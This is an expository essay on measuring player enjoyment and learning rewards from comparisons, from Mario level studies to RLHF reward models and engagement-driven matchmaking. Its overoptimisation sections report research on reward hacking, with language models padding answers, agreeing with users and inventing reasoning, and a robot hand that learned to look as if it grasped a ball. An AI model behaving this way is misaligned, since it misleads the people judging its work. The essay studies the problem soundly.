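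This favours comparisons, but a 34% reversal rate is still high, and it limits how accurate any model can be. Suppose each answer matches a child's settled preference with probability *q*, independently of the other answer. Two answers about the same games then conflict with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), so a 34% reversal rate implies *q* is about 78%. A model that predicted every child's settled preference correctly would still match only 78% of the answers. If Mario players changed their answers as often, the 70 to 74% accuracy in predicting fun may be close to the limit.

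The second experiment supports comparisons less than later papers suggest. Thirty-six adults played *Maze-Ball*, a game about collecting tokens and avoiding opponents, in versions that differed only in how the camera moved. They rated each game on a five-point scale for seven feelings and also compared the games in pairs. Ratings showed significant order effects for fun, challenge, boredom and relaxation, while comparisons showed none. But across all seven feelings, neither method had a significant order effect, and comparisons reversed slightly more often than ratings, 35% of the time against 31%. Yannakakis and Martínez nevertheless cite the study as showing more inconsistency in ratings across both games.

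Yannakakis and Hallam excluded ties from these figures, but say that preliminary results with ties included favoured choices over ratings. They also mention early signs that rating questionnaires take longer to fill in. Their evidence that order affects ratings is reasonably good, but it doesn't show that people are generally more consistent when they compare than when they rate.

A researcher who already has ratings can convert them into comparisons by noting which of two games the same person rated higher. Martínez, Yannakakis and Hallam tested this against the common practice of sorting ratings into "high" and "low" in *Don't Classify Ratings of Affect; Rank them!*. They first used artificial data from 20 simulated people, who rated things on a ten-point scale and differed in their tendency to rate high. They measured success with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when a model puts everything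 in the right order and 0 when its order is unrelated to the true one. Most models trained on rankings reached about 0.9, while models trained on high and low classes passed 0.8 only when the cut-off was near the middle of the scale.

With the real *Maze-Ball* ratings, rankings gave a tau of just over 0.3 for fun and frustration on most sets of pairs tested. Classes did worse, and their results depended heavily on the cut-off. On speech recordings, both methods failed, with tau below 0.1.

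These results are a good argument against splitting a rating scale in two, but a weaker one against averaging ratings. Martínez and colleagues left out methods that treat ratings as ordinary numbers because they considered these wrong in principle. Yannakakis and Martínez mention a 2010 test by Norman in which treating ratings as numbers made little difference to the correlations.

Yannakakis co-wrote all three of these papers and helped develop the preference models they support. But according to Yannakakis (2021), several groups studying emotion moved towards ranking more or less independently.

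Comparisons also require a player to try at least two versions. If she can try only one, a rating is the best a researcher can get. Yannakakis and Martínez accept this, and advise researchers to compare only ratings from the same person and to consider dropping pairs of ratings given hours apart.

### Measuring the body

Researchers have also tried to avoid asking players questions by recording their heart rate, skin conductance, breathing, brain activity, facial expressions and head movements. In the *Maze-Ball* experiment, the models that ranked fun and frustration used ten measurements, including average heart rate, average skin conductance and the final score. They achieved a tau of 0.3, which means they put roughly 65% of pairs in the right order, only slightly better than guessing.

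Sensors can record body signals without making players stop and think. But to train these models, the researchers asked players what they had felt, so any bias in the answers carries over into the models. Sensors may still be useful after training if they let a game estimate players' feelings without interrupting them with more questions.

### From comparisons to a reward model

Developers who use RLHF face the same problem as the Mario researchers, since they have to turn choices between answers into scores. They usually do this with the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two options, the probability that someone prefers A is

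P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

This is the Boltzmann model for two options with β = 1, the formula used earlier for the choice between the easy and hard routes. Equal scores give 50%. A 70% preference means the scores differ by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

The formula also predicts preferences for pairs that nobody has compared. If 70% of people prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, each gap is about 0.85, so the gap between A and C is about 1.7 and about 84% of people should prefer A to C. A developer can check this prediction by asking people to compare A and C.

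To train the reward model, a developer shows it many pairs of answers with the judges' choices and adjusts it to minimise a penalty, −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the judge's choice. Suppose 70 of 100 judges prefer answer A to answer B. If the model scores both answers equally, the average penalty is 0.69. If it scores A higher by 0.85, the average falls to 0.61, because the penalty drops by more in total for the 70 judges who chose A than it rises for the 30 who chose B. If it scores A higher by 2, the average rises to 0.73, because the model now gives A too high a probability and incurs a large penalty for each of the 30 judges who chose B. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probability for A matches the share of judges who chose A.

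This penalty also removes the difficulty that led Pedersen and colleagues to use evolution. It changes smoothly with the scores, so ordinary training methods can calculate which way to adjust every weight without a target score. The size of the adjustment is proportional to 1 − P, so a judgement to which the model gave a 5% probability changes the model 19 times as much as one to which it gave 95%.

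Judges can supply more comparisons by ranking several options at once. Ranking four levels, for example, gives six pairwise comparisons. Survey researchers recently checked such extra comparisons against separate ratings of how strongly people felt, and found that they contained information about preferences. But all the comparisons in a ranking come from one person, so they are no substitute for asking more people.

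### What a comparison leaves out

A choice between two options doesn't record how much the person cares. If 95% of players prefer one version of a menu because it opens slightly faster, and 60% prefer one ending of a story to another and feel strongly about it, the Bradley-Terry gap is 2.9 for the menu and 0.4 for the ending, because the model uses agreement to measure strength of preference. This is sensible when one person makes repeated, slightly erratic choices, since people make fewer mistakes when the difference is large, but less so when the answers come from many people with different tastes.

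The scores also have no natural zero. Adding 10 to every score changes none of the probabilities, so comparisons cannot show whether the best option is any good. The Mario questionnaire collected this information by letting players say that both levels were fun or that neither was, but the researchers discarded those answers before training. An RLHF developer could count a tie as half a win for each side, which would pull the two scores together. "Both" and "neither" would then have the same effect, even though only "both" means the player had fun. To keep the difference, the developer would have to ask separately whether either option was acceptable.

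Memory is a bigger problem when comparing games than in RLHF. Someone judging two short written answers can look back at the first, but a player comparing two levels has to remember the first one after playing the second. In the first Mario study, players tended to name the second game as the more challenging (p = 0.006), so forced choice is subject to order effects too. Shorter levels make the first one easier to remember, which may have helped in the 2013 study, but they also limit what a player can judge. On the short levels, frustration was harder to compare than engagement or challenge. Of the 780 comparisons, 169 produced no clear answer for frustration, against 103 for engagement and 71 for challenge.

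A player can also judge only what she has experienced so far. Pedersen and colleagues acknowledge that their players answered after a few minutes, and that challenge or variety might matter more once people had time to get bored. The problem is worse when somebody compares two pieces of advice from a language model. She hasn't followed either, so she is comparing how good they sound, and she may answer differently in a month.

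### What people judge when they compare

Developers of reward models have also usually assumed that people comparing two clips of behaviour prefer the one in which more reward was collected. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, argue that people more often judge how well someone acted, given the situation. They call the shortfall from the best possible behaviour "regret".

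Suppose a judge is choosing between two clips of Mario. In the first, he starts beside ten coins, but the player is clumsy and collects only four. In the second, only one coin is within reach, and the player collects it. If only coins matter, the first clip has more reward, but a judge who cares about good play would choose the second because that player missed no coins. A developer who assumed she was counting coins would wrongly conclude that she dislikes them.

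Knox and colleagues proved that an observer with unlimited comparisons based on regret could recover a reward function equivalent to the true one. In several settings, this isn't guaranteed under the usual assumption. When they asked people to compare clips of a simulated delivery vehicle, the regret model predicted the answers better, and the rewards inferred with it led to behaviour that suited people better. But regret is harder to compute, because the developer has to work out what the best behaviour would have been.

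The Mario questionnaires are open to a similar confusion. Researchers used the answers to learn about levels, but a player who says a game was frustrating may be describing her own mistakes. In the first study, nothing correlated more strongly with frustration than failing to complete the level. A player who slipped at the last gap on one attempt and cleared it on the next could well give different answers about the same level. The models include measurements of how she played, which help predict her answer, but a designer deciding whether to change the level needs to separate the effect of the level from the effect of her performance. Asking "which level would you rather play again?" might reveal more about the level itself, though how players had done would still influence their answers.

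### Language models as judges

Questions interrupt players and cost money, so developers would like software to answer them instead. *Can Large Language Models Capture Video Game Engagement?* (Melhart, Barthet and Yannakakis, 2025) tested whether language models could judge how engaged people were while watching a game. The study used 80 one-minute clips from 20 first-person shooters. Five viewers had watched each clip and turned a mouse wheel up or down as they felt more or less engaged. Their instructions described engagement in terms of tension, excitement and readiness.

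The researchers divided each clip into three-second windows and recorded whether most viewers' engagement had risen or fallen from one window to the next. They then showed a language model a still frame from each of two consecutive windows and asked it whether engagement had risen or fallen. As in the Mario studies, they left out cases with no clear change.

The best set-up, GPT-4o given examples from the same game, achieved an average F1 score of 0.60, where 1 would be perfect and random answers would score about 0.5. A much smaller model, Gemma 3, scored 0.55, which was not significantly different. Scores varied widely between games, and one model reached 0.89 on some. Most of the language models did better than conventional image classifiers trained on the clips, but overall they fell well short of reproducing the viewers' judgements.

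The language models in the test are now far behind the best available, so newer ones may well do better. The tested models also had less information than the viewers, because they were given only two still images taken three seconds apart, while the viewers had video and sound. A fairer test would give a current model the whole clip.

Even a good score would only show that a model can predict how viewers respond. Someone watching a tense firefight may be gripped while the person playing is miserable, and the clips included no reports from the players. To find out whether a language model could stand in for players, a developer would have to collect comparisons from people who had just played, and test the model on games and players not in its examples.

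## What happens when levels are generated to please the model?

A developer with a model of what players enjoy can use it to decide what to build next. Yannakakis and Togelius proposed a framework for doing this, called experience-driven content generation, which has four parts. An experience model predicts how a particular player will respond to a piece of content. A content representation describes every possible level in a form a program can alter, such as a short list of numbers. A quality measure uses the model to score each candidate level, and a generator searches for candidates with high scores. The player then plays the highest-scoring level, the software records how she plays it, and the cycle repeats.

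The quality measure can work in three ways. A direct measure calculates the score from the level's features, such as the number of routes to a maze's exit. A simulation-based measure scores what happens when an artificial player tries the level, which takes longer. An interactive measure relies on real players during the game. For example, *Galactic Arms Race* evolved new weapons from the ones people fired.

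All three share a weakness. A generator that searches for high-scoring levels will find some that players would enjoy and others that the model overrates.

### Searching for the most enjoyable Mario level

In 2010, Shaker and colleagues designed new *Super Mario* levels for individual players using a model of fun they had trained on players' comparisons of levels. The four measurements that best predicted fun all described how someone had played: the time taken to finish the level, the time spent as large Mario, the time spent running and the number of turtle shells set loose. A designer cannot set any of these directly, so the researchers also gave the model, as inputs, the four level settings that Pedersen and colleagues had varied, such as the number of gaps.

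To design a level, the program combined the record of how the player had just played with each possible set of level settings, and kept the settings with the highest predicted fun. The number of combinations is 12,000 according to the 2010 paper and 14,700 according to *Towards Player-Driven Procedural Content Generation* (Shaker, 2012), which describes the same search. A computer can check either number almost instantly.

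As Togelius and colleagues explain, the search keeps the player's behaviour constant while it varies the level. This is a flaw, because people play differently on different levels. Suppose a simplified model predicts fun as 2*R* + *G*, where *R* is the share of time the player spends running and *G* measures how many gaps the level has, on a scale from 0 to 1 (the formula and numbers are invented). On the last level, a player ran 80% of the time and *G* was 0.2, so the model gives 1.8. The search raises *G* to 0.9, leaves *R* at 0.8 and predicts 2.5. But on a level full of gaps she has to slow down to judge her jumps, and runs only 30% of the time. With her actual behaviour, the same model gives 1.5, so the new level is worse than the old one even if the model is perfectly accurate.

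Shaker and colleagues acknowledged that a player's style would probably change with the level, so they studied the system over many levels in a row. Repetition helps if the program keeps choosing similar levels, because behaviour on one becomes a good guide to behaviour on the next. But the search could settle on a level that looks best only because the program has no record of how the player behaves on the alternatives.

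### Tests on agents and people

Most of the tests used artificial players, which behave consistently and don't get tired. One agent, by Robin Baumgarten, had won a competition for Mario-playing programs, and it ran, jumped and fired almost constantly. The other, by Sergio Lopez, walked, and jumped only when it had to. Each played a sequence of 50 adapted levels, and the researchers repeated this ten times. Predicted fun averaged 69% for Baumgarten's agent and 81% for Lopez's, and both averages were higher than for random levels.

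These results show that the search worked, but not that the levels were fun. The researchers used the same model to choose the levels and to score them, so any level it overrated got a good score. They write that they "do not claim that the algorithms had fun". They ran the same test with four people, whose average predicted fun was between 81% and 94%, but these figures also came from the model.

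In another test, the two agents took turns, swapping every 20 levels, so the first level after each swap had been designed for the other agent. Shaker reports that predicted fun dropped on each of those levels. This is evidence that the system distinguished between the agents' styles. It also shows that a prediction can fail as soon as the play differs from the record it was based on.

The researchers asked only ten people whether they preferred the first adapted level to a random one, and six did. If all ten had chosen at random, six or more would have picked the adapted level 38% of the time, so this result is compatible with no benefit.

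In later experiments, Shaker evolved levels from a much larger range of designs, again with agents as players. Some levels had dead ends, and the agents couldn't turn back, so they stood still until time ran out. The model predicted low frustration for those sessions. A person stuck there would almost certainly have been frustrated, but the model had learned from people who could turn round.

A contest judged by people gives a better idea of what adapting levels to the player achieved at the time. *The 2010 Mario AI Championship* (Shaker, Togelius and colleagues, 2011) describes six level generators competing before 15 judges. Each judge played a test level, and the generators received a record of how it went. The judge then played levels from two of the generators and said which was more fun. The winner, by Ben Weber, did not use the record and made the same sort of level for everyone. It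 won by one vote over a generator that estimated each judge's skill and preferences. With so few judges, most of them presumably researchers attending the conference, the top two could easily have finished in the other order, but adapting to the player gave no clear advantage.

Developers have been slow to adopt the method. Togelius and Yannakakis knew of no commercial game that generated levels from an explicit model of player experience when they reviewed this work in *Emotion-driven Level Generation*.

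### Racetracks that follow an emotional curve

More recent work simulates how each candidate level would play instead of holding behaviour fixed. In *Closing the Affective Loop via Experience-Driven Reinforcement Learning Designers*, Barthet, Branco and colleagues (2024) generated tracks for the rally game *Solid Rally* that were meant to make a player's arousal (how stirred up they feel, pleasantly or not) follow a chosen curve over the race. The curve could rise throughout, fall throughout, or rise, fall and rise again.

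The arousal model uses recordings of more than 100 people who played the game and reported how their arousal changed. To make a prediction, it takes 29 measurements of the current three seconds of driving, such as speed and distance to the other cars, and the same measurements from the previous three seconds. It then finds the most similar moments in the recordings and checks whether the players' arousal was rising or falling.

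A program builds a track from ten pieces, including straights, bends, loops and bridges, and adds simple pieces to close the circuit. A computer-controlled car drives three laps while the model predicts arousal every three seconds. The track earns a higher reward the closer the predictions are to the target curve. Barthet and colleagues compared tracks from a generator based on reinforcement learning with random tracks and with tracks from a genetic algorithm, which combines and alters the best tracks found so far. The table shows how often the predicted change in arousal matched the target. "Unexcited experts" are skilled players whose reported arousal rose at the start and then drifted down.

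| Players and target | Random tracks | Genetic algorithm | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All players, rising arousal | 72% | 84% | 88% |
| All players, falling arousal | 66% | 82% | 82% |
| All players, rise, fall and rise | 57% | 68% | 75% |
| Unexcited experts, rising arousal | 90% | 96% | 97% |
| Unexcited experts, falling arousal | 36% | 43% | 53% |

Both generators did better than random tracks, but the 97% is only seven points above the 90% that random tracks achieved. The model predicted rising arousal for the unexcited experts on almost any track, even though their arousal mostly fell. Barthet and colleagues suspect that the computer-controlled car is the cause. It drives about as well as a beginner, accelerates constantly and ignores the cars around it, so the model is predicting how experts would feel about driving they would never do.

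Simulation therefore no longer assumes that behaviour stays the same, but it does assume that the simulated driver behaves like the player. The recordings also came from a single track, so every new track is outside the model's data. No people drove the generated tracks, and Barthet and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether human reactions would match the predictions.

### Why the best-scoring level disappoints

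Even a model that is right on average will overestimate the quality of the level it ranks highest. Suppose the true quality of levels is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the model's prediction is the true quality plus an independent error with the same mean and standard deviation. Predictions then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The level with the highest predicted score out of 100 therefore scores about 2.5 × 1.41, or 3.5. Since quality and error vary equally, each contributes half of that score on average, so the level's true quality is about 1.8. A developer who could see true quality would have picked a level with a true quality of about 2.5.

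Searching more levels widens the gap between predicted and true quality. The highest-scoring of 10,000 levels has a predicted quality of about 5.4 and a true quality of about 2.7, which is still higher than the true quality of the highest-scoring of 100. With errors like these, more searching improves the chosen levels less than the model predicts, but it never makes them worse.

True quality can fall only if the model's errors are larger for some levels than for others. Suppose one candidate in a thousand is unlike anything in the training data. These strange levels are on average one point worse than the rest, and the model's errors on them have a standard deviation of 5. A set of 100 candidates seldom includes one, so the winner's true quality is still about 1.7. A set of 100,000 includes about a hundred, and one of them nearly always wins, with a score of about 12 and a true quality of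 about −0.5, which is worse than the developer would get on average by picking a level at random. Even if the strange levels were no worse than the others on average, the winner's true quality would be only about 0.5.

The model can be accurate on nearly every level and still cause this, because the search picks out the rare levels that the model overrates most. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the same danger for language models, where training can concentrate on answers whose rewards are greatly overestimated. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible answers. The worst appears only 2% of the time but has the highest reward, so training makes it more common. The reward model would have looked useful before training because it ranked the two common answers correctly.

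### Over-optimised reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to compare pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those comparisons. Finally, they optimised a language model's answers against a small reward model and scored them with the large one.

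They optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score, much as the Mario program picked a level. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes to produce answers that score better. The researchers measured how far either method had moved from the original model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of different answers before and after. For best-of-*n* it equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With *d* as the square root of this divergence, the true score followed these curves:

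best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the results, and this β is unrelated to the β in the Boltzmann model. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, choosing the best of 100 answers would improve the true score by 1.18. The improvement would peak at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers and drop to 1.16 with 60,000. The researchers proposed the best-of-*n* curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested its predictions for up to 60,000.

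Gao and colleagues used the same reasoning as in the 100-level example to show that independent, well-behaved errors could not explain the fall. They attribute it mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may reward length without limit, even though extra length eventually stops improving an answer. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. A larger language model gained less from the process, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance from the original model.

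These experiments used models from the GPT-3 series, and researchers have since found similar problems with newer models and methods. Some developers now train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve fitted these methods too. Correcting for the length of answers did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports over-optimisation with all the main training methods and with best-of-*n* selection. According to the survey, padding answers, agreeing with the user and making up reasoning work together to raise models' scores.

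Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the benefit depends on the amount of data. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence, they found that the greatest possible improvement is roughly proportional to

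√min(log *M*, *K*).

The amount of data or the amount of optimisation, whichever is smaller, sets the limit, and increasing the other doesn't help. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers and give no evidence about the quality of the rest, so a developer can do no better than pick the best of those 2*M*. The expected quality of the best of *N* normal draws grows roughly as the square root of log *N*.

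More data therefore helps slowly, since increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises √log *M* only from 2.5 to 3.6. The formula fitted the experiments very well, though for the smallest reward model a curve based on log *M* fitted about equally well. Aouad and colleagues did not test human preferences or train a language model by reinforcement learning, so we don't yet know whether the formula holds in those cases.

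### Limiting the search

One remedy is to search less. For best-of-*n* sampling, *K* is about log *n* − 1, so the formula implies that the number of candidates worth considering grows at most roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. The Mario search checked 12,000 combinations with a model trained on 458 clear preferences about fun, which looks excessive by this standard. But the formula treats each candidate's quality as independent of the others, whereas Mario levels with nearly the same settings are nearly identical, so one comparison can improve the model's predictions for many levels.

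Restricting the kind of content matters at least as much as restricting the number of candidates. The first Mario generator could vary only four settings, each within a fixed range, so it couldn't produce anything very strange, or any excellent level that needed a fifth setting. Developers still have trouble knowing when to stop searching, because the model's score generally keeps rising after true quality has started to fall. To find where quality peaks, they need a separate measure of it.

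### Penalties for moving too far

Developers who use RLHF often subtract a penalty from the reward, proportional to the KL divergence from the original model. The language model can then give an unusual answer only if the reward model scores it highly enough to outweigh the penalty. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked no better than stopping training early. At any given KL divergence, it raised the small reward model's score without measurably improving the true score. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

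The KL divergence is also a crude measure of danger, because a language model can change its wording a lot without affecting the quality of its answers, while a small, targeted change can exploit an error in the reward model.

Game developers could use a similar penalty. The racetrack model already searches its recordings for similar moments, but it makes a prediction even when the closest match is poor. The generator could lower a track's score in proportion to its distance from the closest matches, or reject tracks that are too far from the data. With recordings from only one track, however, a strict limit would leave little room for new designs.

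### Using several models

Averaging the predictions of several models cancels out some of their errors. In the example of the 100 levels, averaging four models with independent errors would raise the true quality of the chosen level from 1.8 to 2.2. But models trained on the same players tend to make the same mistakes. If half the variance of the errors were common to all four models, the true quality would rise only to 2.0. Averaging would not have corrected the prediction of low frustration in a dead end if all the models had learned from people who could turn round.

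Disagreement between the models is also useful as a warning. To learn about players, Togelius and colleagues proposed looking for levels on which models disagree. A generator meant to please a player should instead avoid those levels, or at least rate them by the lowest prediction. Ensembles, or groups, of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", according to the title of a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, cited by Aouad and colleagues.

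### Asking people again

The other remedies keep the search close to the model's training data, whereas new human judgements extend that data to the levels or answers the search has found. In a game, this also deals with the problem of fixed behaviour, since the new data include records of how people play the new levels. Barthet and colleagues suggest using people's comments on the generated tracks to steer the generator.

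Gao and colleagues estimated how much this would help a language model. If the developer trains a new reward model at regular intervals, *k* times in all, their reinforcement learning curve becomes

*R* = *d*(α − β log *d* + β log *k*).

Collecting new judgements therefore adds β*d* log *k* to the true score. Because of the logarithm, going from one round to two helps as much as going from four to eight, although the latter needs four times as many new rounds. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, but the researchers tested neither assumption. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation but helps less each time.

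A developer also needs some judgements that are not used in training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing the finished system on them, because a high score from the reward model is not enough. The Mario researchers could have done this by asking many more than ten people to compare adapted levels with random ones.

New judgements can correct a model's predictions of what people will choose, but people sometimes choose badly. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. Its judges preferred what looked like a successful grasp, so a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would have rewarded the hand for appearing to grasp the ball without grasping it.

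## Is what keeps people playing what they value?

To compare two versions of a game, companies that run online games usually look at what players do next, such as starting another round, coming back within a fortnight or spending money. They rarely ask players which version they liked better. Records of behaviour cover every player and can be collected without interrupting anyone. But they measure engagement, and someone can keep playing a game she no longer enjoys much or would like to give up. Several companies have changed the difficulty or matchmaking for large groups of players and published what happened to these measures.

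### Difficulty that keeps people playing

*Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games* (2017) describes a system that the publisher Electronic Arts used in several of its games. The system models a player's progress as a network of levels, with a probability attached to each step, and sets the difficulty to maximise how long she is expected to stay in the game. Many other DDA systems instead apply a rule of thumb when they detect signs of boredom or frustration. The company observed up to 9% more engagement, with a neutral effect on revenue.

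A toy example shows how this objective can conflict with what a player wants. She is on the last level of a game and gives up for good after 10% of her losses. If *w* is her chance of winning an attempt, she tries again with probability 0.9(1 − *w*), because she has to lose and then not give up. The expected number of attempts is 1 / (1 − 0.9(1 − *w*)), and her chance of finishing is *w* times that number. The last column of the table is for a case where passing the level leads to 20 more rounds on average.

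| Chance of winning an attempt | Expected attempts | Chance of passing the level | Expected rounds if 20 more follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2 | 98% | 20.7 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 71% | 17.9 |
| 0% | 10 | 0% | 10 |

On the last level, a system that maximises the number of rounds played will give players a 20% chance of winning rather than an 80% chance, even though far more of them then leave without finishing. If the system could set any difficulty, it would make the level impossible. Some players like a very hard last level, but the system would set one even for players who don't.

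The conflict disappears when enough of the game remains. A player on an impossible level makes ten attempts on average before she gives up. Winning takes one attempt, so a win keeps her playing longer only if it leads to more than nine further rounds. In the middle of a long game it usually does, so a system that maximises rounds will help her win. The same objective can therefore serve a player well for months and badly at the end, and a developer who checked it only on the early levels would miss the problem.

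### Easier puzzles and more spending

Ascarza, Netzer and Runge (2025), in *Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games*, studied a free puzzle game with plenty of levels still to come. The game is similar to *Candy Crush Saga*, and players match coloured pieces to pass levels in a fixed order. The company earns money from advertisements and from selling virtual coins, which players can spend on extras that make a level easier or on passing a "gate". Gates appear every 20 levels from level 40 onwards, and anyone who doesn't pay the equivalent of about a dollar has to wait five days.

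The company wanted to keep players who were drifting away, so it tested easier boards on people who had passed level 20 but had played fewer than 20 rounds in the past week. It made the boards easier by raising the chance that neighbouring pieces would share a colour. The increase ranged from 20% to 100% and was largest for those who had played least. About 330,000 players qualified during the roughly 50-day experiment, and the company randomly chose 42% of them to get the easier boards. The table compares the two groups, and its figures for play and spending are from the first day.

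| Outcome | Normal boards | Easier boards |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds won | 37% | 51% |
| Rounds played per person | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| New levels passed per person | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Rounds in which the player used an extra | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| Rounds with a real-money purchase, per 1,000 people | 5.7 | 6.9 |
| Played again the next day | 29.5% | 32.2% |
| Played again within 7 days | 64.3% | 66.8% |
| Played again within 14 days | 74.3% | 76.3% |

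Over 30 days, players with easier boards played on one more day than the others and completed ten more rounds, which Ascarza and colleagues describe as an increase in engagement of about 20%. They also spent more money. The company had expected them to spend less, and its records seemed to support this, because players were more likely to spend on hard levels than on easy ones. Easier boards did reduce the use of extras in any single round, but people played more rounds and were more willing to pay when they reached a gate. Ascarza and colleagues think that making progress had strengthened players' wish to continue.

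The company assigned the boards at random, so this is strong evidence about what players did, but it is weaker evidence about what they valued. Winning half of one's rounds may well be more pleasant than winning a third, and the players who came back had chosen to. However, some of the extra money went on avoiding a five-day wait that the company had created to sell a way round it. Some of the players who drifted away may also have found better uses for their time. The effect on next-day returns is valuable to the company, but it amounts to about one extra player in every 37, so we can infer little from it about how most players felt about the change.

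### Choosing who loses

In a game between people, each win is somebody else's loss, so a company can't make everyone win more often. It can only influence who loses and when. Most matchmaking systems pair players of similar skill, on the assumption that people like a fair match. *EOMM* (Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues, 2017) proposed pairing them in whatever way would keep the most people playing. Most of the researchers worked at Electronic Arts, and they used data from one of its games. The table gives some of their figures for how often players stopped playing for a week after different runs of results, with the latest result listed last.

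| Last three results | Players who then stopped for a week |
|---|---|
| Loss, loss, win | about 2.7% |
| Win, win, win | 3.7% |
| Win, win, loss | 4.9% |
| Loss, loss, loss | 5.1% |

The system first uses skill ratings to estimate how likely each player in a possible pair is to win. It then predicts each player's risk of leaving after a win, a loss or a draw, given their recent results, and adds the two players' risks together. Finally, it searches for the set of pairs that gives the lowest total risk across everybody in the queue.

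Suppose Ann has lost her last two matches and Bea has won hers. If Ann wins, the table gives risks of leaving of 2.7% for her and 4.9% for Bea, a total of 7.6%. If Bea wins, the risks are 5.1% for Ann and 3.7% for Bea, a total of 8.8%. Ignoring draws, the average total would be 8.2% for an even match and 7.7% if Ann were good enough to beat Bea nine times out of ten. The system will therefore tend to match a player on a losing run with somebody she can beat, preferably somebody on a winning run. This makes Bea more likely to leave, but the total still falls because Ann's risk drops by more.

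The example treats the table as if the results caused people to leave. They may have, but people who lose three times in a row also differ from those who win three times, for instance in skill, and the weaker players might have left anyway.

Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues tested their system in simulation, not on players. They fitted a model to 36.9 million matches and used it to simulate queues of 100 to 500 people, counting a player as lost if she did not play again within eight hours. In the four larger queues, their method kept 0.3% to 0.9% more players per round than matching by skill. In the smallest queue it kept about 1% fewer, which the researchers attributed to chance and the limited choice of opponents. Their headline average of 0.7% excludes that queue. The simulation also used the same model to choose the pairs and to determine who left, so, like the tests on generated *Mario*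 levels, it could not reveal the model's mistakes.

The researchers suggested that the benefit would build up to 15% over 20 rounds. *Matchmaking Strategies for Maximizing Player Engagement in Video Games*, a later study by Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei in *Management Science*, proved that such gains have a limit, because every decisive match has a loser, however players are matched, and losing eventually drives people away.

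The simplest version of their model shows where the gains come from. Players are either strong or weak, a strong player always beats a weak one, and anyone who loses twice in a row leaves. If everyone meets opponents of equal skill, a player who has just won will get through an average of five more matches without leaving, and one who has just lost will get through three. If two strong players have just lost and two weak players have just won, equal matching pairs the strong players with each other, so one of them loses again and leaves. If each strong player meets a weak one instead, nobody leaves in that round. With equal matching from then on, the four players can expect to get through 20 matches between them, compared with 16 with equal matching throughout.

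The improvement leaves the weak players worse off. The number of matches each can expect to play falls from five to four, while each strong player's rises from three to six. The objective is the total number of active players over time, so it doesn't specify how the company should divide the losses among players.

Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei then fitted a more realistic model to data from the online chess site Lichess and calculated that the best policy would produce 4 to 6% more engagement than matching by skill. The data covered 5.4 million matches, according to *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing, Study Finds* (2026), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS. Again, no players were actually matched this way, and the result depends on the model's assumptions about why people leave. In some versions of the model, random matching did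 2 to 6% worse than matching by skill, so matching by skill seems to be a good policy for engagement even if it is not the best one.

According to its abstract, *Matchmaking Strategies for Maximizing Player Engagement in Video Games* also found that "pay-to-win" systems, in which players can buy an advantage over others, can increase engagement when most players are weak, because the purchases change the mix of skill. Many players object to pay-to-win as unfair, but a count of active players reflects that objection only if it makes people leave.

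### Players who complained and came back

Skill-based matchmaking in *Call of Duty*, a series of online shooters, has long been controversial. Many players say that it makes every match exhausting and that they would prefer a more random mix of opponents. Activision's *Matchmaking Series* (2024) describes a test of a change in that direction. For a month in early 2024, the publisher loosened the limits on skill differences for half of the North American players of *Modern Warfare III* and kept the usual settings for the other half. Skill remained a factor in matchmaking for both groups.

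Activision sorted players into ten equal groups by skill and compared each with its counterpart under the usual settings. Fewer players returned within 14 days in every group except the most skilled tenth, where more did. Quitting mid-match became more likely for 80% of players and less likely only for the top tenth. One-sided matches became more common for everyone. The weakest 20 to 30% got fewer kills per minute, the top tenth got more, and the players in between saw no significant change.

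The white paper calls the fall in returns significant but shows its size only in a chart. It concedes that the effect "may appear small" but argues that it would compound. If weaker players leave, those just above them become the weakest, start losing more, and leave too. Eventually even the best players would be in the middle of the range. This is a reasonable worry, but a one-month test couldn't show such a spiral, and Activision presents it as a forecast. Friends who play together can also be in different halves of an experiment, which makes the two groups harder to compare.

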